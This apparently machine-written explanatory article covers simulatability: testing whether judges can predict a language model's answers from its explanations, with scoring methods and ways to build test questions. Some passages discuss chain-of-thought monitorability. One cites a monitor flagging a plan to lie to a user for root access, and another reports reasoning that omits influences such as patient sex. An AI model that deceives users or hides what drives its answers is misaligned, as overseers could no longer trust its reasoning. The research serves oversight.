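# Simulatability: testing whether people and language models can predict a model from its reasoning

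## Predicting a model's answers from its reasoning: the basic idea

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. It can also write out reasons for its answers. Simulatability is the degree to which someone who has read those reasons can predict what the model will answer. To test it, a researcher shows a judge a question, the model's answer and its stated reasons, and asks the judge to predict the same model's answer to a new, related question. The researcher then puts the new question to the model and compares its answer with the prediction. The judge can be a person or another language model. The model being tested is called the explained model.

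Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduce the test with an example about birds in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader who relies on this explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it does, the explanation passes the test because the reader predicted the answer correctly, even though the explanation and the second answer are both false. If the model correctly answers "no", the explanation fails because it led the reader to expect "yes", and the model cannot have used the rule that all birds can fly to produce both answers.

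Chen and colleagues call what the reader builds up this way a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves across many inputs. People with a correct mental model know what the system can and cannot do, and so when to rely on it. An explanation that fits only the question it came with does little to help people learn this.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged whether a system was interpretable by "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted experiments that could measure the quality of an explanation with ordinary people and simplified tasks, without first building a real application. Two of their proposals concern simulation. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts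 the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and finds what to change in the input to get a different, desired output.

Counterfactual simulation now usually means predicting the model's answer to an edited or related question, called the counterfactual input. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had the researcher edit the input and asked people only to predict the model's output, because this scales better than collecting inputs that people invent themselves. In the eagle example, the 2017 task would have the reader find a creature for which the model answers "no", while in the 2020 version the researcher supplies the penguin and the reader predicts the answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim had left room for "related variants", and later authors, including Chen and colleagues,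 kept the name for the prediction task.

In forward simulation, when the judge must predict the same output that the explanation is about, the explanation often reveals the answer. For example, anyone who reads that eagles can fly because all birds can fly already knows the answer about eagles. Researchers call this label leakage. Hase and Bansal found the same problem with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model near one input by a simple weighted sum of features, because a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability for the output. They avoided leakage in their own forward test by never asking participants to predict the model's output on an example that had been explained. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again.

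The counterfactual form is now the usual one for free-text explanations. Another reason to use it, according to Chen and colleagues, is that reading an explanation for every input is a tedious way to learn how a model behaves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) uses a typical current set-up, which keeps a background passage fixed and changes the question about it. The judge predicts the model's answer to the changed question once without the explanation and once with it, so that the explanation gets no credit for what the judge could have guessed anyway.

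### How an explanation can mislead

Language models produce two main kinds of explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer. For example, the model answers "yes" and then writes a justification. A chain of thought comes before the answer. The model writes out steps of reasoning, then gives an answer that depends on the text so far.

Nothing in the procedure for producing a post-hoc explanation ties it to whatever produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a separate text generator that has learned from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its explanations will be convincing, but there is no guarantee that they have anything to do with the decisions. They imagine a court that receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes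 the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They think this may be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on an explanation that is only convincing.

Chen and colleagues expected a chain of thought to be more revealing than a post-hoc explanation because the answer depends on it, but this dependence can be slight. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that when a question is easy, the model may be able to answer it without writing anything down, so its chain of thought may be a rationalization, just as a post-hoc explanation may be.

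Even when a model needs its chain of thought to answer a hard question, the text can omit something that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult thyroid cases to diagnose. They kept the cases in which a model had less than a one percent chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without its chain of thought, so the reasoning certainly contributed. Then they compared how often the model reached that diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and the chains of thought almost never mentioned the influence. The comparison gives a rate over many answers and cannot identify which ones were influenced. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need the written text for one part of the job, such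 as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another fact about the patient affects the answer through a single pass of the network and leaves no trace in the text. Someone who read only the reasoning would have no reason to expect the diagnosis to change if the patient's sex were different, and would sometimes be wrong.

### Neighboring concepts

Several other words for the quality of an explanation are in use, and authors do not always keep them apart.

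Plausibility is how correct and coherent an explanation seems to a reader. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. This explanation is plausible, and a reader would confidently expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "no", so the explanation fails the test. An implausible explanation, such as the claim that all birds can fly, may still pass.

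Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of offering a model's weights, the numbers set during training, as the explanation. The weights are perfectly faithful, since they are the process, and a computer can run them to reproduce the model's behavior, but they are useless to a person. A simulatability score therefore depends on who is judging. For instance, a language model may follow reasoning in a language the person does not read, while a person may understand a terse remark through common knowledge that a small model lacks.

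Legibility concerns only whether a reader can follow the text. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade it from 0 to 4, and a chain of thought can score 4 even if it is confused or uninformative about the final output. For example, a clear paragraph on the structure of feathers, followed abruptly by "yes", would be legible but would give a judge no information about penguins. Conversely, reasoning in Chinese about an English question scores 0, although a judge who reads Chinese might predict the model from it very well.

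Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect a behavior or influence that the monitor's designers specified in advance, such as deceiving a user. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a chain of thought that contains a plan to lie to a user to obtain root access, which is full control over the user's computer. A monitor can flag this plan without predicting any of the model's other answers. Conversely, a judge might predict a model's answers to a thousand questions about birds without learning whether it would ever lie for root access. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) treat readable text, faithful text and the actual detection of harm as separate conditions, any of which can fail. They also note that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for its GPT-6 Astra.

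### The dispute over faithfulness

Faithfulness is the hardest of these related concepts to separate from simulatability, and researchers disagree on whether to try. Chen and colleagues call simulatability a special case of faithfulness because earlier work often tested faithfulness by training a program to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. On this view, simulatability is the same test, except that the predictor must be human.

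In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. They measure faithfulness by how much the explanation improves those predictions. In their example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, but the model gives different answers, so age must have mattered. A faithful explanation of the first answer would have mentioned age, which would have helped a judge who read it predict the second answer.

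In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) are more cautious. They repeat Chen and colleagues' classification but use the score as a measure of usefulness, and they explicitly do not claim that the explanations they tested are faithful. They write that an explanation can improve prediction and still be "post-hoc or persuasive rather than diagnostic". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is equally cautious and calls an explanation that helps the judge "useful for simulation".

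This depends largely on what faithfulness means. If it only means that the explanation predicts the outputs, Chen and colleagues are right almost by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg mean something stronger, that the explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Inferring this kind of faithfulness from good predictions requires an extra assumption, which they state explicitly: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They find this assumption in much of the literature, including work on forward simulation, and leave open whether it is valid. It is easy to doubt, because two children can both answer 56 to seven times eight even if one uses repeated addition and the other has memorized the table.

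Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. The system highlights parts of its input as the supposed grounds for its decision, choosing random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and do better at their own task, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system decides. These users are judging whether to accept an output, not predicting a new one, so the case does not refute Mayne and colleagues. It does show that an explanation can carry information about a model without describing its reasoning.

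Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations help because the model knows something about itself that outsiders don't. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the judges more, which they take as evidence that a model has some privileged knowledge of itself. But the other models' explanations helped nearly as much. Those models have no access to the process they are explaining, so a large part of the gain cannot depend on such knowledge.

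Failed predictions seem to be more informative than successful ones. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were exchanged, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle cannot fully explain its first choice. But a prediction can also fail when the model's answer is consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader will predict that the model answers "yes" for pigs, but if the model wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer "no".

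It seems best, then, to treat simulatability as evidence about faithfulness rather than a form of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy, and the proxies can give different results on different tasks and models. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that simulation tests evaluate faithfulness and intelligibility together, so a low score may mean that the explanation was wrong about the model, or only that the judge could not use it.

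## How predictions are turned into a score

### From one explanation to a precision score

To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues first have a language model write follow-up questions. Someone who has read the explanation should be able to predict GPT-4's answers to them. For the question about the BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and gave the scarcity of pork as its reason. Chen and colleagues show three follow-up questions, which ask whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, whether a pepperoni pizza is difficult to find there, and whether a café is easy to find there. Their experiments used ten questions per explanation for StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and six for a second task, in which the model picks the more helpful of two replies to a post.

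The judge has to infer GPT-4's answers, and people disagree about how much inference is allowed. One model's explanation for why a monkey would not outlive a human was that monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

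Chen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by framing the task as logical entailment. The judge decides whether the original question, the answer and the explanation together imply an answer to the follow-up question. The judge must accept any relevant claim in the explanation, even a false one. For example, if a model writes that an elephant weighs about one pound, the judge should expect it to say that an elephant can't defeat a tiger. The judge may use outside knowledge only to fill gaps. If the explanation implies no answer, the judge abstains, and the question doesn't count toward the score.

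In the Casablanca example, pork belly is pork, so the judge predicts "yes". The explanation doesn't mention pepperoni, but the judge knows that it usually contains pork and again predicts "yes". Nothing in the explanation bears on cafés, so there the judge abstains. The researcher then puts the questions to GPT-4 and computes the simulation precision:

precision = correct predictions ÷ questions on which the judge made a prediction

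GPT-4 answered "no" about pork belly, so that prediction was wrong. The precision is 0 out of 2 if it also answers "no" about the pizza, and 1 out of 2 if it answers "yes". The café question doesn't affect the precision.

Judges often abstained. They could infer an answer to only about 59 percent of the StrategyQA questions, even though the language models had written them to have predictable answers, and to about 79 percent of the questions on the other task. Precision therefore covers only the questions whose answers judges can infer from the explanation, so a very narrow explanation can score well. If GPT-4 had written only that BLTs are hard to find in Casablanca, a judge could have predicted its answers to near-copies of the original question and little else.

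For this reason Chen and colleagues add a second measure, simulation generality, which is higher when the predictable questions differ more from one another:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two different predictable questions

Chen and colleagues' poster illustrates this with the claim that humans do not consume meat. A reader can use that claim to predict answers about Christians, Americans and children, whereas the claim that Muslims do not consume meat supports predictions only about Muslims.

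Chen and colleagues measured the similarity of two questions in three ways. BLEU counts shared sequences of words. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the questions. Jaccard similarity removes common words such as "is" and "the", then divides the number of words the questions share by the total number of different words in the two questions. In the pork belly question, this leaves "hard", "find", "pork", "belly" and "Casablanca", and in the pizza question it leaves "difficult", "find", "pepperoni", "pizza" and "Casablanca". The questions share two words out of eight, so their similarity is 0.25 and their generality is 0.75.

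The same set of StrategyQA questions had a generality of 72.9 percent when measured with BLEU and 29.6 percent with cosine similarity, so a generality figure means little without the name of the measure. Chen and colleagues also found almost no correlation between generality and precision (at most 0.048), so neither can substitute for the other.

To check that precision can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, researchers took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and had it write a post-hoc explanation for the answer it had rejected. The model's ordinary explanations had a precision of 83.4 percent, and these forced explanations had a precision of 38.2 percent. On yes/no questions, 38.2 percent is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which makes sense if the forced explanations lead people to predict the opposite of what the model otherwise answers.

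This result is reassuring, but the test only requires telling an ordinary explanation from a defense of the wrong answer, which is much easier than ranking two reasonable explanations. Some of the 45-point difference may not depend on the reasons in the text. The judge can also see which wrong answer a forced explanation supports, and a judge who ignored the reasons and carried that answer over to similar questions would also do badly.

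### The no-explanation baseline

A judge might have predicted most of the answers without reading the explanations, so a precision of 83.4 percent does not by itself show that the explanations were informative. Anyone who expects a capable model to know that penguins cannot fly will predict "no" to the penguin question anyway. If the new question closely resembles the original, the judge can often predict correctly by repeating the original answer.

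Mayne and colleagues had language-model judges predict how 18 explained models would answer yes/no and other two-way questions in fields such as health, business and ethics. Given only the original question and answer, the judges predicted 64 to 75 percent of the answers correctly, depending on the explained model. When they also saw the explanations, they predicted 70 to 82 percent correctly.

The unaided score also depends on the judge. In one part of their experiment, Hong and Roth added supporting facts to the questions. Two judges predicted the model's answers to the same set of these questions without seeing explanations. The stronger judge predicted 62.7 percent of the answers correctly, and the weaker judge 40.5 percent.

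The remedy is to have the judge predict each answer twice, first from the original question, the model's answer and the new question, then with the explanation added. The accuracy without the explanation is the no-explanation baseline, and the difference is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A gain near zero means the explanation added little, and a negative gain means it misled the judge more often than it helped.

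The judge sees the original answer in both conditions, which keeps the gain from including what the judge learns from that answer alone. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the judge saw only the new question. Under this baseline, the smallest Qwen 3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest gain in its family, although it did poorly under the usual one. This model almost always chose the same one of the two possible answers, so a single example of its behavior told the judge a lot. The judge saw that example only together with the explanation, so the gain measured the effect of both.

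If a judge can abstain, its precision can fall even when explanations help it predict more answers correctly. Suppose that without explanations a judge attempts only the 20 easiest of 100 questions and gets 19 right, a precision of 95 percent. With explanations it attempts 60 and gets 51 right, a precision of 85 percent. The two accuracies in the gain must therefore cover the same questions. Mayne and colleagues had each judge make a prediction for every question it received, while Hong and Roth report how often the judge guessed, how accurate the guesses were and the overall accuracy.

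### Normalizing the gain

The higher the baseline, the less room there is for improvement. A judge who is right 95 percent of the time without help can gain at most five points, however good the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

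An NSG of 1 means that the judge made no errors with the explanation, and an NSG of 0 means that the explanation brought no improvement. Two invented cases show how much the division can matter:

| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 10 points | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 25% |
| Case B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 points | 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 50% |

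Case A has the larger gain, but case B has the larger NSG. In case A, the explanation cuts the judge's errors from 40 to 30 per hundred predictions, a reduction of a quarter. In case B, it cuts them from 10 to 5, a reduction of half. The gain is more useful for estimating how many more predictions people will get right after reading explanations, and the NSG is more useful for estimating what share of the judge's errors the explanations remove.

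Reversals also happen in real data. In Mayne and colleagues' results, explanations by Qwen 3 8B produced a slightly larger gain than those by Gemini 3 Flash (8.1 points versus 7.8) but a lower NSG (29.2 percent versus 30.8). Both differences are well within the margin of error.

Normalizing magnifies measurement errors when the number it divides by is small. Suppose the baseline is exact and the accuracy with explanations could be off by two points either way. The NSG would then lie between 20 and 30 percent in case A, and between 30 and 70 percent in case B. Scores can also become very negative. If a judge falls from 95 to 85 percent, the NSG is −200 percent, whereas the highest possible score is 100 percent. Researchers therefore need to average the accuracies over many questions before dividing. On a single question that the judge already predicts correctly without help, the formula would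 divide by zero.

Nor does normalizing make results from different judges comparable. The weakest of Mayne and colleagues' five judges, Qwen3-32B, improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent with explanations, which works out to an NSG of 34 percent. The strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, an NSG of about 23 percent. (The stronger judge saw only about a sixth as many pairs of questions, so the comparison is rough.)

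This is partly because the judges tend to overpredict changes in the answer. When the explained model kept the same answer on the new question, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 20 percent of the time with it. Gemini 3 Flash did so 17 percent of the time without it and 12 percent with it. Mayne and colleagues take this to mean that explanations correct a bias in the judges, and that accuracy with the explanation is therefore the better guide to faithfulness. But a judge with a poor baseline can also make an explanation look more valuable, since some of the gain may come from leading the judge to predict that the answer will stay the same, which a better judge would have predicted anyway.

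### Label leakage and the leakage-adjusted score

Subtracting a baseline is not enough when the judge has to predict the same answer that the explanation is about. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this older form of the test. The models in the study answered questions with three options, and the baseline showed the judge only the question. An explanation that just repeated the model's answer would therefore have produced a large gain.

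One question asks what marathon runners might be prone to if they push themselves too hard, and offers passing out, death and exhaustion as answers. The model's explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A judge can pick the model's answer from this explanation without seeing the question.

Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, because a good reason for an answer usually points to that answer. They estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85 percent of the time on one dataset and 97 percent on the other. To test whether an explanation still helps when leakage is held constant, they computed the score as follows.

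1. The judge predicts the model's answer from the explanation alone. If the prediction is correct, the item counts as leaking. If not, it counts as non-leaking.
2. The judge predicts the answer from the question alone, and again from the question and explanation together. The item scores 1 if only the prediction with the explanation is correct, −1 if only the prediction without it is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong.
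3. The researcher averages these scores separately for the leaking items (LAS₁) and the non-leaking items (LAS₀).
4. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score is the plain average of the two:

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2

Equal weights keep the leaking items from dominating the score just because there are more of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 100 lower it by 10 points. The average gain over all items is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5.

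The adjustment changed the results considerably. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, one system explained each answer after choosing it. The judge, a small language model that the researchers had trained for the purpose, predicted 92.3 percent of this system's answers from the questions and its explanations, and 90.1 percent of human answers when given human-written explanations. But the human explanations had an adjusted score of 14.7 points, while the system's score was −1.3, with a margin of error of about four points. On the other dataset, where the task is to say how two sentences are logically related, the judge predicted 93.7 percent of another system's answers using its explanations, yet their adjusted score was −15.8. Hase and colleagues traced this low score to the non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the judge.

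The split into two groups is rough. With three options, a judge that learns nothing from an explanation will still guess the answer about a third of the time, and each lucky guess puts an item in the leaking group. The judge also misses some leaks. When three of the researchers took its place on 600 items, they found that 87 of the 214 explanations it had classed as non-leaking did give away the answer. Using more than two levels of leakage usually changed the score by less than one point. Half of the score can depend on a small group of items, which makes some estimates very uncertain. For example, the best system on the sentence task scored 6.7 points, with a margin of error of 4.5.

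Chen and colleagues use counterfactual questions partly because asking about a new input avoids much of this problem. If GPT-4 had explained its answer by writing only that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca, that would reveal its original answer, but a judge would still have to work out what GPT-4 will answer about pepperoni pizza. In Mayne and colleagues' version, the judge also sees the original answer in the baseline, so an explanation that merely repeats it adds no information.

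An explanation can still determine the answer to the new question, as "all birds can fly" does when the question is whether penguins can fly. But the judge reaches that answer by applying a general claim to a new case, which is what the test is meant to measure.

### The ceiling set by inconsistent answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question "yes" one time and "no" another, and even a perfect judge cannot always predict which. If a model answers "yes" 80 percent of the time, a judge does best by always predicting "yes", which is still wrong in one case out of five. The NSG formula counts these unavoidable errors as room for improvement.

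Mayne and colleagues measured the effect for two models by asking each one every new question many times. They then calculated the score of an imaginary judge who always predicted the model's most frequent answer to each question. This judge would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured values of 35.6 and 34.9 percent. With baselines of about 71 percent, the judge would correctly predict about 94 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers and 97 percent of Gemma's.

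Inconsistency therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between the measured values and 100 percent, but it does affect comparisons between models. Although Qwen3-32B and Gemma have almost identical measured values, Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 46 percent of what was attainable for that model, and Gemma's achieved 38 percent.

Some of the remaining gap has causes other than unfaithful explanations. The imaginary judge knows the most frequent answer to every question, which no explanation of a single answer could convey. An explanation may also be accurate but omit a feature that the new question changes. But a model's inconsistency does not fully excuse its explanations. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful model would report its uncertainty, and they never saw a model do this.

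A researcher could remove this ceiling by asking the model each new question several times and scoring the judge against the most common answer. This would take many more queries and measure something slightly different, since a user normally gets one answer and has to rely on it.

### Uncertainty when the judge predicts twice

A gain compares accuracy with and without the explanation on the same questions, so the two accuracies are not independent. An answer that is hard to predict without the explanation will often be hard to predict with it. Treating the accuracies as if they came from separate samples usually makes the gain look less certain than it is.

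The correct calculation starts from the difference on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1, as in Hase and colleagues' score. Let b be the share of questions on which the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and c the share on which it turns a right prediction into a wrong one. For n independent questions:

gain = b − c

standard error = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

If the explanation in case A corrects 150 of the 1,000 predictions and spoils 50, the gain is 10 points with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7.3 to 12.7 points. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from about 5.8 to 14.2. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired yes/no results, uses the same counts of corrected and spoiled predictions and ignores the 800 questions on which correctness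 did not change. Reporting both counts is useful because a gain of 10 points could also come from 400 corrected predictions and 300 spoiled ones, in which case the explanations would be much less dependable.

The NSG is a ratio, and the simplest way to estimate its uncertainty is the bootstrap. The researcher draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping both predictions for each question together, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher computes the two accuracies and the NSG from this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the resulting NSG values.

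Often the questions are not independent either. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, up to ten questions depend on one explanation, so a misleading explanation may lead the judge to get most of them wrong. A thousand predictions therefore give less information when they cover 100 explanations than when they cover 1,000. The bootstrap should account for this by resampling whole explanations, each with all its questions.

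The same applies when several judges answer the same question, since five judges who are all misled by one explanation have not failed independently. Drawing whole questions, with every judge's predictions attached, accounts for this. It shows how much the score might vary with other questions, but not with other judges. Mayne and colleagues used a clustered bootstrap across their five judges, which gave an interval of 33.5 to 37.7 percent for Qwen3-32B's NSG of 35.6 percent. To compare two explained models on the same questions, the researcher should compute the difference between their scores in every bootstrap sample, because the two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

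## Which new inputs the judge is tested on

Changing the kind of question can change a score far more than resampling suggests, because resampling only shows how much the score might vary with other questions of the same kind. Hong and Roth changed how they made the follow-up questions while keeping the explained model, its explanations and the judge the same. GPT-4's chains of thought raised the stronger judge's accuracy by 1 point on one set of questions and by 23 points on another. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B both had an NSG of about 35 percent on the main questions, but 9.4 and 2.9 percent, respectively, on a set about social stereotypes.

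A simulatability score therefore depends on both the explanations and the inputs the judge is tested on. Researchers have made these inputs in several ways, and each method tests something slightly different.

### Questions written by a language model

The simplest method is to ask a language model for related questions, as Chen and colleagues did for the BLT in Casablanca. This works for almost any subject, but a related question can depend on things the explanation never mentioned.

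Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from Chen and colleagues' paper. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, explaining that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The judge can learn from the explanation that the model compares weights and takes a pea to weigh 1 gram, but not what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A bill weighs about 1 gram, so a judge who assumes the model has this right will predict "yes". If the model uses half a gram instead, the prediction will be wrong even though the explanation was accurate. Mayne and colleagues conclude that such a question mainly tests the model's knowledge of the world.

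This problem is hard to remove completely. A judge who expects GPT-4 to answer "yes" about pepperoni pizza is assuming that GPT-4 has learned what pepperoni is made of. That assumption is much safer than one about the weight of a banknote. The problem gets worse as the new question moves further from the original.

The wording of the prompt used to generate questions also matters. Chen and colleagues wanted questions that a reader of the explanation could answer. Hong and Roth gave the question-writing model only the original question and answer, and asked for a follow-up whose answer it could confidently guess from them. A model that follows this prompt will tend to write questions whose answers a judge can also predict without the explanation, so the explanation can add little.

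### Controlled edits to the wording

When a language model writes a new question freely, the researcher does not control what changes. Hong and Roth therefore also made follow-up questions using four fixed kinds of edit. They based the edits on the philosopher H. P. Grice's idea that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as needed. Each edit manipulates one or two of these expectations.

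| Edit | Example | Model's answer changed | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip | Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan? → Would it if sea level were 4,000 meters higher? | 53% | 1.48 |
| Lexical substitution | Could a cheetah outrun a car? → Could it outrun a sports car? | 40% | 0.20 |
| Scalar adjustment | Do all birds fly? → Do some birds fly? | 40% | 0.18 |
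| Added context | Is this animal a good pet? → Is it, given that it is a large wild tiger? | 35% | 1.26 |

The distance is the number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one question into the other, adjusted for length. Questions that language models wrote freely had distances between 0.63 and 0.78, and the explained model changed its answer on 50 to 53 percent of them.

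For a presupposition flip, GPT-4 reverses the original answer, works out what would have to be true for the reversed answer to hold, and writes that condition into the question. The models changed their answers on only 53 percent of these questions, so a judge who always predicted the opposite of the original answer, without reading any explanations, would do barely better than guessing.

Some flips are difficult to predict because it is unclear which of the reasons in the explanation was decisive. GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because the two have different purposes, shapes and weights and the game would probably damage the awards. The follow-up asks whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the reasons about shape and weight, but it is unclear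 from the explanation whether the remaining ones are enough for a "no". It seems fair to count this against the explanation, since a reader who knows which reason was decisive understands the model better than one who has only a list.

Lexical substitution replaces a term with a synonym or a broader term from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. (The cheetah example doesn't quite fit, because "sports car" is narrower than "car".) The replacement should keep the meaning close to the original, but the models changed their answers 40 percent of the time. Either many replacements alter the question more than Hong and Roth intended, or small changes in wording are enough to change the models' answers. In the second case, even a good explanation of the original answer may not help the judge much.

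Scalar adjustment moves a word up or down one of 14 handwritten scales, such as the one that runs from "always" to "never". Added context uses one or two of the supporting facts that StrategyQA supplies with each question. These facts can make the explanation unnecessary. Most people would predict a "no" about the tiger without knowing anything about how the model reasons. The stronger judge gained only 1 point on the added-context set, because it already predicted most of the answers.

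Hong and Roth regard a set of questions as more informative when explanations raise the judge's accuracy more. This is a sensible way to find questions that leave no room for an explanation to help. It would be a poor way to choose questions for a final score, because a researcher who reported only the set with the largest gain would be reporting the best case.

### Neighboring records from real data

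An edited question can describe something that never happens, and a model's answer to it is weak evidence of how the model treats real cases. Some earlier tests inserted random words into a sentence, which may make it incoherent or change nothing important. A more careful method, by Matton and colleagues, has a language model list the concepts in a question and then changes one concept at a time. When Mayne and colleagues tried it on their own material, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month.

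Changing one concept at a time also misses reasons that work in combination. Mayne and colleagues wanted inputs that differ in more than one way but still describe plausible cases, so they looked for pairs of similar records in existing tables of data.

1. They sorted numbers into ranges. For example, ages in the heart disease data became under 40, 40 to 50, 50 to 60, and 60 or over. They then removed duplicate records.
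2. For each record, they found all the others that differed from it in at most two features. The number of differing features is called the Hamming distance. They skipped any record with fewer than ten such neighbors.
3. They built a balanced group around the record by alternately adding neighbors with the same correct answer and neighbors with a different one. If a group stayed too lopsided, they dropped it.
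4. They turned each record into a short description with a template.

One of their examples shows why two differences are useful. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave the company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time there, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, entry-level position, age and education. The employee in the new record had more education and more years at the company. GPT-5.2's explanation suggests that this employee will stay, while Claude's still suggests leaving. The models did give different answers, and all five judges predicted each model correctly from its own explanation. When given the other model's explanation, all five were wrong.

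The balance constraint keeps a group from consisting almost entirely of, say, healthy patients. In such a group, a judge could do well with a capable model by always repeating the original answer. But the constraint balances the correct answers, and the judge has to predict the model's answers, which were often wrong. Qwen3-32B averaged only 55 percent accuracy across the six datasets that have correct answers. Balancing also means that the groups don't reflect the real proportions of healthy and sick patients. And because records with few neighbors drop out, the test omits the most unusual cases, where a user might most need an explanation.

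The questions come from seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs from each. The questions are whether a patient has heart disease, whether a patient has diabetes, whether a patient's breast cancer will return, whether an employee will leave, whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, whether a bank's marketing led a customer to open a term deposit, and which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The medical, census and bank data are collected records, while the employee data are synthetic. For the driving dilemmas, Mayne and colleagues generated 15,000 scenarios and paired those that had the same types of characters in different numbers.

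They chose the limit of two features as a compromise. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, they allowed up to one, three or five features to differ and found that the NSG fell steadily as the distance grew. One would expect this if an explanation mostly describes how the model treats similar cases. It also means that scores can be compared only when they come from tests with similar distances. Even a limit of two is not quite the same distance in every dataset, since the diabetes records have eight features and the heart disease records have thirteen.

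Most questions people ask a language model do not come from a table. To show that the score can be used for ordinary text, Mayne and colleagues had a strong language model apply Matton and colleagues' method to a collection of questions about social stereotypes, with the added requirement that the new questions be possible. In one of the questions in the collection, a truck driver asks for advice on raising money while a professor makes mistakes in the paperwork, and the model has to say who is incompetent. Qwen3-32B scored 9.4 percent on this collection and Gemma scored 2.9 percent. The method may not be the reason for these low scores, because the driving dilemmas, which also test for social bias, had the lowest NSG of the seven main datasets, with an average of 6 percent compared with 43 percent for diabetes.

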